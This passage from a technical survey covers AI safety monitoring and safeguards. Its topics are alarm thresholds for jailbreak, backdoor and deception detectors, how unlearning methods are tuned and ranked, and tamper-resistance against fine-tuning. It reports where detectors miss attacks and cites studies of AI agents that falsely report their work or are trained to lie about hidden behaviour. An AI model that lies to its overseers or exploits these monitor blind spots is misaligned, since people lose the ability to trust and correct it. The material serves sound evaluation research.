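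Increasing the steering strength can also reduce safety. Guan and colleagues steered the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B harder whenever a detector flagged its reply, and at some detector thresholds this made attacks more successful. Replacing the flagged replies with a refusal worked much better, cutting the average success rate of the two attacks from 63.9% to 5.6%. The detector used the activations of a separate, larger model that had not undergone the fine-tuning.

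## Alarm thresholds for detectors of unsafe behavior

The detector that Guan and colleagues used to catch unsafe replies has its own hyperparameter, the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. Developers usually choose a threshold that flags only a small share of harmless inputs, such as 1% or 5%. This share, called the *false-positive rate*, is often several times higher than intended on real users' traffic.

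Many detectors are *linear probes*. A probe takes the activation h at one layer of the model and computes a score:

s = w · h + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training on labeled examples. The developer must also choose the layer, as in steering. The detector raises an alarm if an input's score is above the threshold τ.

In the two-dimensional example used earlier for steering, suppose that w = (3, 4), b = 0, and the two requests the model answered were harmless. The refused requests score 39 and 25, and the answered ones score 14 and 0, so a threshold of 20 separates them. But the harmful request at (2, 1), which the model would wrongly answer, scores only 10. Any threshold low enough to catch it also flags the harmless request that scores 14.

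### AUROC and the operating point

Papers usually report a detector's AUROC, which equals its detection rate averaged over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. Most of that range is useless, since nobody would run a detector that flags half of all harmless requests.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can catch from 0% to 96% of harmful inputs at a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches none if every harmful input scores higher than 95% of harmless inputs and lower than the other 5%. In that case, lowering the threshold until the false-positive rate is just above 5% catches all of them.

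Real detectors can come close to this extreme. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to spot AI agents that give users false reports about their work. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 7 of 37 false reports at a false-positive rate of 1%, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%.

Those false-positive rates apply to each turn of an agent's work, and the benchmark's tasks take 16 turns on average. If the turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would cause false alarms on 15% of honest 16-turn tasks, and a 5% rate would cause them on 56%.

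### The calibration rule

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give the standard rule for setting τ. The developer scores n harmless examples, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the one with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

where a is the target false-positive rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 examples and a target of 1%, k is 990.

This works because the next harmless input, if it comes from the same population as the 999 examples, is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when they are ranked together by score. It raises an alarm only if it lands in one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 1%. For a target of 1%, the rule needs at least 99 examples, because with fewer, k is larger than n and no score has rank k.

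The 1% false-positive rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and the rate from a single small set can be far from it. Yun and colleagues tested the rule on a detector of adversarial images with a target rate of 5%. With 100 calibration images, the false-positive rate on other images varied between draws of the calibration set with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.6 points.

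The argument depends on the calibration scores and the new score being *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. This fails if new traffic comes from a different population. For example, a developer might calibrate on neatly written questions and then get users who paste in code or swear at the model. If such prompts tend to score higher, they land in the top ten places more than 1% of the time, and collecting more neat questions does not help. Yun and colleagues' 5% threshold flagged 79% of harmless images after pixelation and 35% after the addition of random noise, but 5.2% after a change in brightness.

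The calibration examples also have to be separate from those used to train the detector or choose its layer. A probe tends to give unusually low scores to the harmless examples it was trained on, so a threshold set using those examples would be too low.

### A million requests a day

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector catches 80 of those. *Precision* is the share of alarms triggered by harmful requests.

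| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 80 | 49,995 | 0.16% |
| 20% | 80 | 199,980 | 0.04% |

If each alarm takes one minute to check, the service needs 21 people working eight-hour days at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 104 at 5%. The looser threshold would normally catch more harmful requests, but its precision would be only 0.2% even if it caught all 100. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.008%, and setting that threshold with the calibration rule would require more than 12,000 harmless examples.

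Precision also depends on how common harmful inputs are, which AUROC does not reflect. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) finds that in a hypothetical deployment with 100,000 interactions, precision can vary more than tenfold while the detector's AUROC stays the same. It also points out that the acceptable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. A false alarm does less damage if it leads to calling the customer back before a large money transfer than if it leads to blocking the customer's calls.

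### Tidy prompts and real users

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how thresholds perform on real users' prompts. They tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, on four older chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The four main detectors were a linear probe, MTK, GradSafe and HiddenDetect. MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. GradSafe compares gradients instead, and HiddenDetect looks for activity related to refusal.

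Tehabsim and colleagues first set each threshold for a false-positive rate of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. MTK stayed near 5% on other Dolly prompts. On harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model, and the probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8%. Of the 16 combinations of detector and model, only HiddenDetect on Mistral kept to the 5% false-positive rate on the ToxicChat prompts.

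The small calibration set explains little of this. With 200 examples, chance could plausibly push the rate up to about 9%, but most of the measured rates were higher. MTK also raised fewer false alarms when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on the same number of ToxicChat prompts. Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts, perhaps partly because MTK and the probe had other Dolly prompts among their harmless reference examples.

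Resetting the thresholds on about 1,000 harmless ToxicChat prompts brought the false-positive rates close to the target, but the detectors then caught far fewer attacks. The table gives the probe's results, with detection averaged over twelve kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged, 5% on Dolly | Attacks caught, 5% on Dolly | Attacks caught, 5% on ToxicChat | Attacks caught, 1% on ToxicChat |
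|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

On Llama-2, the probe caught 95.4% of attacks at a threshold that also flagged almost one in five harmless prompts. At a threshold that flagged at most 1% of harmless prompts, the probe caught about a third of attacks.

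At the 1% budget, the probe caught 41.6% of attacks on Llama-3, the best result for any of the four detectors. MTK had a higher AUROC on that model (0.962) and caught more attacks at the 5% budget (74.2%), but only 17.4% at 1%. A developer who chose between them by AUROC would therefore pick the worse detector for the 1% budget.

Detectors also miss some kinds of attack almost completely, which the averages don't show. One of these attacks, SAA, adds a fixed template and a string of odd characters to the request. MTK's AUROC for SAA on Llama-2 was 0.942, but MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The prompts' scores lie in a narrow band around the threshold, so an ordinary calibration error can determine whether the detector catches nearly all of them or very few.

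MTK is also sensitive to the choice of reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew new ones at random and kept the test prompts the same, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The random seeds in MTK's released code, which determine this draw among other things, gave the highest average AUROC out of about 50 seeds for three of the four models and the second highest for the other, so results from those seeds are close to the best case. Four seeds picked at random would do this well less than one time in a million. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about how MTK's developers chose the seeds.

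Adding a missed attack to the reference prompts can reduce detection of other attacks. On Llama-3, adding prompts that resembled SAA raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average detection of the other eleven kinds of attack from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, average detection of the other kinds fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of SAA fell too.

### Good rankings, bad thresholds

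A detector may need a new threshold in a new setting even if it can still tell harmful from harmless inputs there. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a secret trigger activates. Many services speed up a large model by having a small one propose the next few tokens, which the large one accepts or rejects. When a trigger activates a backdoor, the large model starts producing text that the small one does not predict, and the acceptance rate usually drops.

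The average acceptance rate on harmless requests was about 0.83 for math problems and 0.68 for summarization. A threshold set just below the usual range for math would therefore flag many ordinary summaries. The detector's AUROC was still 1.000 for math, 0.979 for chat, 0.965 for code and 0.874 for summaries. Wen and colleagues conclude that an operator can keep the same detector but should calibrate the threshold on representative traffic.

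*CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) measured how many false alarms such a shift can cause in phishing detection. The study trained ordinary text classifiers on older public emails, set the thresholds for a false-positive rate of 1%, and ran the classifiers on a collection from 2025. These classifiers take emails as input rather than a model's activations, but their thresholds come from harmless examples in the same way. The table gives the actual false-positive rates.

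| Source of legitimate mail for calibration | Word-frequency classifier | Embedding classifier | CyberCane |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 22.9% | 20.2% | 5.4% |
| CEAS 2008 | 8.8% | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Ling-Spam, an academic mailing list | 71.7% | 93.6% | 26.9% |

The two classifiers raised 9 to 94 times as many false alarms as the budget allowed. At a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day, the thresholds calibrated on SpamAssassin would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day instead of 100. With that calibration source, the classifiers still ranked the new mail well, with AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.984.

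Hakim and colleagues also tried a more cautious threshold, set above the score of every legitimate email in the SpamAssassin validation set, but the embedding classifier still flagged 8.9% of legitimate mail. The change in legitimate mail caused these false positives. When they kept the legitimate mail the same and only replaced human-written phishing with phishing written by language models, no method's false-positive rate rose above 1.2%.

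CyberCane, the paper's own detector, scores an email mainly by its similarity to known phishing, so legitimate mail affects only the threshold. This design reduced the overrun but did not eliminate it. When calibrated on SpamAssassin, CyberCane caught 86.4% of phishing emails, compared with 99.7% for the embedding classifier. The source of the calibration mail mattered at least as much as the choice of detector. Calibrating on the broad traffic in CEAS gave far better thresholds than calibrating on a single mailing list.

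### A probe for deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a linear probe for deception that other researchers have since tested widely. They trained it on activations from a model told either to be honest or to deceive, and set its threshold so that 1% of replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, score above it. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at this threshold.

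In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. AUROC could not have revealed the problem because it does not depend on the threshold.

Cooney and colleagues then trained probes of the same design on newer models and again set the thresholds on Alpaca. They also built a second probe that reads activations while the model answers the follow-up question "did you lie?" The table compares models prompted to lie with models that learned during training to lie about a hidden behavior. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. All figures are medians.

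| Probe | Kind of lying | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design | Prompted | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design | Trained | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up question | Prompted | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Follow-up question | Trained | 0.75 | 0.65 |

On trained lying, the two probes have the same AUROC, but the first is barely better than guessing at its threshold. If the scores of lies and honest replies followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, and the second probe comes close to that. The first probe would probably do better with a different threshold but would still be a weak detector.

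The first probe also did poorly when Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models to keep one of the same secrets, so its failures may not come from training. The kind of lie seems to matter, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) supports this with a comparison of 2,000 deception probes. On one dataset, the AUROC was 0.374, so honest replies mostly scored higher than deceptive ones. A probe matched to the type of deception raised it to 0.697. Recalibration cannot help here because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

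### Recalibrating on deployment traffic

When a detector still reliably ranks unsafe cases above safe ones, developers can reset its threshold using traffic from the deployment itself. This works well for false alarms. In Yun and colleagues' test, it brought the false-positive rate back to 4.5–5.4% for all five image changes, including pixelation, which had raised it to 79%. Developers have to repeat the reset as traffic changes, and Wen and colleagues recommend using recent requests.

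Recalibrating a threshold requires harmless examples, but real traffic is unlabeled. If harmful requests are rare, a developer can treat all traffic as harmless. In the service with a million requests a day, a threshold set to flag the highest-scoring 1% would flag 10,000 requests, of which at most 100 are harmful, so the false positive rate would still be about 1%. This method fails when attacks are common. If 5% of requests were attacks and the detector ranked them all at the top, flagging the top 1% would miss four-fifths of them.

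Hakim and colleagues tested a way to recalibrate on unlabeled mail that contained a lot of phishing. They fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores and treated the lower one as legitimate mail. On the 2025 emails, the best trained classifier still had false-positive rates of 5.0% and 8.3% with two of the calibration sources, and 0.8% with the third. CyberCane's rate fell to 0.3%, but with SpamAssassin calibration its detection rate dropped from 86.4% to 62.1%. The method worked better for the trained classifiers on older emails, where the best one had false-positive rates between 0.2% and 3.4%.

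Because harmful requests are rare, it is much harder to measure how many of them the new threshold catches. A random sample of 1,000 requests from the example service has about a 10% chance of containing any. To find 50, reviewers would have to label around 500,000 requests. They could read only the requests that raised alarms, but then they would not see the harmful ones that the detector missed.

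Developers can substitute published attacks, as Tehabsim and colleagues did, but these may differ from what the service's own users try. Small samples are also a problem. Zhang and colleagues' 7 detections out of 37 give a 95% interval for the detection rate of about 10% to 34%. A developer who has just recalibrated can therefore know the false-positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point and still have little idea how many harmful requests get through.

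## Tuning and ranking unlearning methods

Unlearning trains a model further so that it no longer shows dangerous knowledge, whereas a detector leaves that knowledge in the model and tries to catch people using it. Developers can use unlearning to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, private facts or copyrighted books without retraining a large model from scratch. The settings are hard to choose because the model has to get much worse at one thing without getting worse at anything else.

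### The forget term and the retain term

The developer needs two collections of text. The *forget set* contains what the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains examples of what it should keep. Most methods minimize a loss with two parts:

total loss = forget term + λ · retain term

The simplest version, gradient difference or GradDiff, uses the ordinary training loss for both parts but reverses its sign on the forget set. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, give it as

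− average over forget set of ℓ(y | x) + λ · average over retain set of ℓ(y | x)

Here ℓ(y | x) is the negative log probability that the model assigns to the answer y given the prompt x. Minimizing the total makes the forget answers less likely and the retain answers more likely, and λ sets the balance between these two effects.

The retain term can't fall below zero, but the forget term has no lower bound. Cutting the probability of a forgotten answer from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%, even though the model has practically lost the answer at 1%. Over a long run, training therefore keeps lowering this probability and begins to damage other knowledge.

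Many newer methods add a safeguard that prevents runaway forgetting but gives the developer one more setting to choose. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) replaces log p with p^β · log p, where p is the probability of a word and β is the added setting. This expression reaches its minimum at p = e^(−1/β), which is 13.5% for β = 0.5 and 0.7% for β = 0.2.

### RMU

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on activations instead of answer probabilities. It appeared in 2024 together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.

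The developer picks a layer, a random direction u of length 1 and a size c. In the version that Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, describe, training minimizes

average over forget set of ‖h − c·u‖² + λ · average over retain set of ‖r − r₀‖²

Here h and r are the activations at that layer for forget and retain text, and r₀ is the original model's activation for the same retain text. The forget term pushes the activations for all forget texts towards one meaningless point, so that later layers can no longer distinguish between them. The retain term keeps r close to r₀.

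Suppose a forget text has the activation (3, 4) and u is (1, 0). The table shows how c changes the pull on it.

| Size c | Target | Squared distance | Activation a tenth of the way there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 20 | (2.8, 3.6) |
| 10 | (10, 0) | 65 | (3.7, 3.6) |
| 100 | (100, 0) | 9,425 | (12.7, 3.6) |

With c = 1, an activation that has moved a tenth of the way to its target still points in almost the same direction as before, and the later layers may process it correctly. With c = 100, it already points mostly along u. But a large c also makes the retain term small relative to the forget term. If λ is 100 and training has shifted a retain activation by (1, 1), the penalty is 100 × 2 = 200. That is three times the forget term at c = 10 and about 2% of it at c = 100, so a developer who changes c has to reconsider λ too.

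As with steering strength, the same value of c can mean different things in different papers. Shkabrii and colleagues give u a length of 1, whereas *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) draws each entry of u at random between 0 and 1. In a layer with 2,048 numbers, that makes u about 26 units long, so the same c puts the target about 26 times as far from zero.

| Setting | Too low | Too high |
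|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | The model barely changes | It loses retained knowledge too |
| Number of training steps | The model still knows the forget set | Damage spreads to retained knowledge |
| Size c | Forget activations stay readable | The retain term stops mattering |
| Retain weight λ | Retained knowledge suffers | The model barely forgets |
| Layer | Forget texts may still look like similar retain texts | Earlier layers may still hold the knowledge |

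The entries for the layer are reasoning from how the method works, not measurements.

Some of the harm RMU does may come from the method itself. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them while keeping the majors. RMU removed the occupations, but accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19%, even after a search over layers and other settings. Their own method, PINT, kept that accuracy at 97%.

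### One learning rate for every method

Many comparisons run all methods with the same learning rate and number of training rounds, even though the methods minimize different losses and need different settings. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier benchmarks for models that take both images and text, and five of them used one configuration for every method.

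Chew and colleagues built a benchmark from 139 real and familiar people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They tested nine methods on two models, using new photographs and reworded questions. The score was a model's average result on the concepts it should keep minus its average on the ones it should forget.

KL Min is a relative of GradDiff that keeps the model's predictions on retain data close to the original ones. At a shared learning rate of 10⁻⁵, RMU clearly beat KL Min, which seemed to have no effect. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, KL Min beat RMU by a wide margin. This is the hyperparameter deception that Cooper and colleagues warned of, since either learning rate would have looked like a reasonable choice.

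A single unlearning method can succeed or fail depending on its learning rate. Chew and colleagues trained a model to answer "I don't know" about certain fruits. After eight rounds of training, three learning rates up to 10⁻⁴ had left the model's knowledge essentially unchanged, and only a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ worked.

They also plotted every configuration by how much it damaged forgotten and retained concepts. Many configurations damaged both equally, which means the model forgot indiscriminately. After a separate hyperparameter search for each method, the best methods damaged the forgotten concepts far more than the retained ones. GradDiff cut one model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about photographs of forgotten concepts from 75% to 4%, but it also cut accuracy on retained concepts from 72% to 48%.

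On the other model, Qwen3-VL-8B, RMU reduced accuracy on photographs of forgotten concepts from 89% to 2%, but accuracy only fell from 86% to 84% when the question named the concept in words. The model still had the knowledge but could no longer connect the picture to it. Chew and colleagues ran RMU only at layer 7, so another layer might have given a different result.

Their search was also too narrow to settle the ranking. Eight of the methods have a learning rate, which was tuned separately on each of the two models. In 11 of those 16 searches, the best rate was the highest one tried. KL Min ranked third on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the search went up to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and seventh on Qwen, where it stopped at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the model forgot almost nothing. A wider search could have changed its rank on Qwen.

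### No single score to tune on

A developer can tune an image defense to maximize robust accuracy, but unlearning has no equivalent score. The original model scores best on retention and a model that outputs nonsense scores best on forgetting, so every tuning rule involves a tradeoff between the two.

Ideally, an unlearned model would behave like one that never saw the forget set. Some benchmarks provide such a model for comparison. TOFU, for example, contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so researchers can train a small model with or without some of them. Dorna and colleagues used TOFU to compare eight methods on forgetting, utility and privacy. Their privacy score measures how closely an unlearned model resembles the model trained without the forget set under attacks that test whether a text was in the training data.

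Besides GradDiff and RMU, they tested NPO, which applies weaker updates to answers the model has already unlearned, and SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO. AltPO trains the model to give plausible false answers, and UNDIAL trains it to match its own predictions, adjusted to make the words it should forget less likely. IdkNLL and IdkDPO train it to say "I don't know". The last two columns combine the scores using harmonic means, and higher is better in every column.

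| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Forgetting and utility | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.009 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
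| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Including privacy in the score moves GradDiff from first place to last and SimNPO from sixth to first, even though the trained models are the same. GradDiff makes the forgotten answers so improbable that the model no longer behaves like one that never saw them. The retrained model, which is the ideal result, scores 0.31 on forgetting and 0.99 on utility, for a harmonic mean of 0.47. Six of the eight methods beat that score, which suggests that judging by forgetting and utility alone rewards forgetting too much.

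Yet Dorna and colleagues tuned on that criterion. They excluded privacy from tuning because the privacy score requires a retrained model, and a developer who had one would not need unlearning. They report allowing each method 27 trials, but the grids they list contain between 20 and 27 combinations.

The tuning rule is realistic, but it affects the ranking. The search tends to pick settings that forget too much, and the three-part score then penalizes GradDiff for the setting picked. A GradDiff setting that forgets less might have done much better on privacy. SimNPO's first place therefore depends on the tuning rule as well as the three-part score.

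Dorna and colleagues also defend tuning on the forget set. In their view, a developer who knows which answers to delete can reasonably keep checking until they are gone. Chew and colleagues object that a model that fails to recognize Tokyo Tower in a few training photographs may still recognize it from another angle. Tuning on the forget set is reasonable when the goal is to delete 400 known answers, because the developer can check every one. But hazardous knowledge can come up in questions that nobody has listed, so safety work needs the stricter test of examples outside the forget set.

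The forgetting score can also be wrong. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with the forget-set facts and 30 without them, then checked how well twelve metrics distinguished the two groups. ROUGE, which counts word overlap with the correct answer, had an AUROC of 0.79. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer the model must see to complete the rest, had an AUROC of 0.92. It was the most reliable metric overall after they also compressed the models and trained them on the forget set again.

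Even extraction strength can mislead a hyperparameter search. Yüce and colleagues tuned on the difference in extraction strength between the retain and forget sets because it takes little compute to measure. Two methods scored almost the same on this measure, 0.712 and 0.717. But when a language-model judge assessed the resulting models' answers to reworded questions, the methods' net unlearning scores were 35.4 and 78.1, where 100 is perfect.

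Yang and colleagues selected GradDiff settings for six models using a similar score. A judge then rated the models' answers to forget-set questions for fluency, relevance and correctness. The ratings were between 5.0 and 6.3 before unlearning and below 0.4 afterward, probably because the text had become incoherent. As with V-Steer's strongest settings, a model that could barely write scored well on a test for unwanted content.

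### The frontier over all settings

Shkabrii and colleagues ran about 2,400 configurations of seven methods on eight benchmarks, instead of picking one configuration for each method. The runs took roughly 2,000 GPU hours. They plotted how much each model forgot against how much utility it kept. A method's *frontier* is the best utility that any of its configurations reached at or above each level of forgetting.

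They summarize a frontier by the area under it. Forgetting runs from 0 for the original model to 1 for the target, and utility is measured as a share of the original model's. Suppose method A keeps all of its utility up to 30% of the target, 90% of it from there to 70%, and 60% from there to the full target. Its area is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.84. Method B keeps 95% of its utility up to 90% of the target but only 30% beyond that, so its area is 0.885. B has the larger area, but a developer who needs complete forgetting should choose A.

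PINT, which trains the model so that its activations reveal as little as possible about the next word of a forgotten text, had an average area of 0.95, while none of the six older methods exceeded 0.90. PINT's lead was largest in a test of removing artificial noise that Pawelczyk and another researcher had added while training a model for an earlier study. In that test, PINT made the noise undetectable and kept 91% of the model's utility, compared with 63% for the best alternative.

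Comparing frontiers keeps an author from making a rival method look bad with one poor setting, which matters because PINT is Shkabrii and colleagues' own method. The comparison still favors methods tested at more settings, as in the forty-setting example, and some scores are based on only 100 questions. PINT's largest lead is on the noise benchmark, where every method had nine runs, so that lead is one of its best supported.

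A frontier also depends on how forgetting is measured. On a collection of news articles, every method lost at least a third of its utility before it answered questions about the articles as poorly as a retrained model. When the test was instead whether the model could reproduce the articles word for word, PINT matched the retrained model while keeping 91% of its utility. Plain gradient ascent, which has no retain term, kept 83%, and RMU kept 68%.

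### New datasets and new models

Yang and colleagues found that the best settings for one dataset or model often failed on another. In their example, a developer needs up to seven rounds of tuning to find good settings and six more after the model or data change. Starting from the old settings generally led to good new ones faster than searching from scratch.

Chew and colleagues' searches show a similar shift for LLMU, another method based on gradient ascent. They tried the same four learning rates on both models, and the best was 5 × 10⁻⁵ on LLaVA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ on Qwen.

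Unlearning also depends on when the model learned the facts. With identical settings, Chew and colleagues' models lost facts from recent fine-tuning much faster than facts from their original training. TOFU's facts about invented authors come from fine-tuning, while the hazardous knowledge in WMDP comes mostly from original training. Settings that work on TOFU may therefore be too weak for the cases that matter most for safety.

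A developer can't tell from the training loss when the balance of forgetting and retention starts to get worse. Yang and colleagues found that the loss kept falling steadily while this balance first improved and then declined.

UnlearningSoup requires fewer training runs because it mixes the weights of models already trained. It tries six to eight mixtures of the original model and two unlearned ones, then keeps the best. For a small model, a training run took 10 to 20 minutes and a quick evaluation took about 3 seconds, so UnlearningSoup used roughly 70% less GPU time than seven rounds of tuning. On TOFU, it also raised the combined score of forgetting and retention for all seven methods on all six models.

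As with PINT, the method's inventors tested it themselves. Seven rounds of tuning is a short search, and a longer one might have closed the gap. The inventors also chose both the tuned models and the mixtures by extraction strength, which is part of the combined score.

### Which rankings hold under equal search

Three of these studies searched settings separately for each method and ranked the results. The table shows where four well-known methods came.

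| Comparison | Methods | GradDiff | NPO | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorna and colleagues, forgetting and utility | 8 | 1st | 4th | 6th | 5th |
| Dorna and colleagues, with privacy | 8 | 8th | tied 4th | 1st | 2nd |
| Chew and colleagues, LLaVA | 9 | 1st | 9th | not tested | 5th |
| Chew and colleagues, Qwen | 9 | 2nd | 9th | not tested | 4th |
| Yüce and colleagues, TOFU | 9 | 9th | 8th | 5th | 3rd |
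| Yüce and colleagues, public figures | 8 | 5th | 7th | 6th | not reported |

GradDiff's rank depends on how unlearning is scored. It does well when the score rewards thorough forgetting and badly when the score penalizes a model for forgetting too much. More tuning can't resolve this difference, because the scores reflect different developer goals.

SimNPO's lead over NPO is more consistent. SimNPO beat NPO in three of the four comparisons that include both, the exception being the score that leaves out privacy. It also beat NPO on all six models in Yang and colleagues' tuned results on TOFU.

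RMU usually performs better than earlier reports suggest. Yüce and colleagues found that it outperformed several newer methods once they tuned it properly. On TOFU, it had a net unlearning score of 85.9, compared with 62.8 for SimNPO and 75.6 for SatImp, a method from 2025. But each figure comes from a single run, and in a test by Shkabrii and colleagues, RMU still damaged knowledge of closely related facts after tuning.

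The range of learning rates searched may affect the ranking of methods that teach the model to say "I don't know". IdkNLL produced the least forgetting of the eight methods in Dorna and colleagues' comparison, which tried learning rates up to 5 × 10⁻⁵. A method of the same kind came second and third in Chew and colleagues' rankings, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Chew and colleagues trained small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, which usually calls for higher rates, so the two studies' learning rates aren't directly comparable. Still, IdkNLL might have ranked higher with a wider search.

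The top rankings of the newest methods are the least certain. PINT and ATWU, which Yüce and colleagues developed, both came first in comparisons that their inventors ran. Chew and colleagues, who tested no method of their own, got the best results from GradDiff and SCRUB, which were among the oldest and simplest methods.

When Yang and colleagues carefully tuned seven unlearning methods on WMDP, the differences in forgetting narrowed. All seven lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 53% to between 27% and 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The methods differed more in their effect on general knowledge, with accuracy on a broad test falling from 58.5% to between 44% and 53%. Even when a model scores near guessing, someone with access to the weights can often recover the hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning.

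## Safeguards against fine-tuning, tested with re-tuned attacks

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune them, and a few steps of training are often enough to remove its safeguards. Researchers call this *tampering*, a term that also covers changes to a released model's activations. Some safety methods aim to make a model tamper-resistant, meaning that its safeguards survive such training. The attacker can choose the data, the learning rate, the number of steps and everything else about the training run, so a claim of tamper resistance is a claim about how far the defender can limit the attacker's best result across an unusually long list of settings.

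### RepNoise and TAR

Domenic Rosati and others introduced RepNoise (representation noising) in 2024. It trains the model to turn its activations for harmful questions and answers into random noise at every layer, much as RMU does at one layer. The aim is to leave no harmful information for later fine-tuning to recover. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) summarize the original claim that a defended Llama-2-7B-Chat model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. RepNoise's developers warned that high learning rates could break the defense.

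TAR (tampering attack resistance) applies the idea of adversarial training to weights instead of images. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with an unlearning step similar to RMU. They then run 750 rounds of a second kind of training. In each round, they simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, check how far the attacker got, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would have done worse. The training minimizes

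λ_TR · average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the released weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low if the attacked model still has no knowledge of hazardous text, and L_retain is low if the released model still behaves normally on harmless text.

The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues first maximized the attacker's training loss, but the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They then maximized entropy instead, so that the attacked model would spread its predictions almost evenly over all possible next words. With this change, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

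The original paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and tested 28 attacks. The current version claims resistance to hundreds of steps and tests 26 attacks. Its results on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, are below.

| Safeguard | General knowledge | Hazardous biology, before attacks | Hazardous biology, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
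| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR lowers the model's general-knowledge score by almost 13 points, and its main setting, λ_TR, controls the tradeoff between general knowledge and resistance to attacks. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, the model scored 62.5% on general knowledge and, after the attacks, 39.9% on hazardous biology. Raising λ_TR to 4 lowered the biology score by 4.7 points, which means more resistance, but also lowered the general-knowledge score by 7.8 points.

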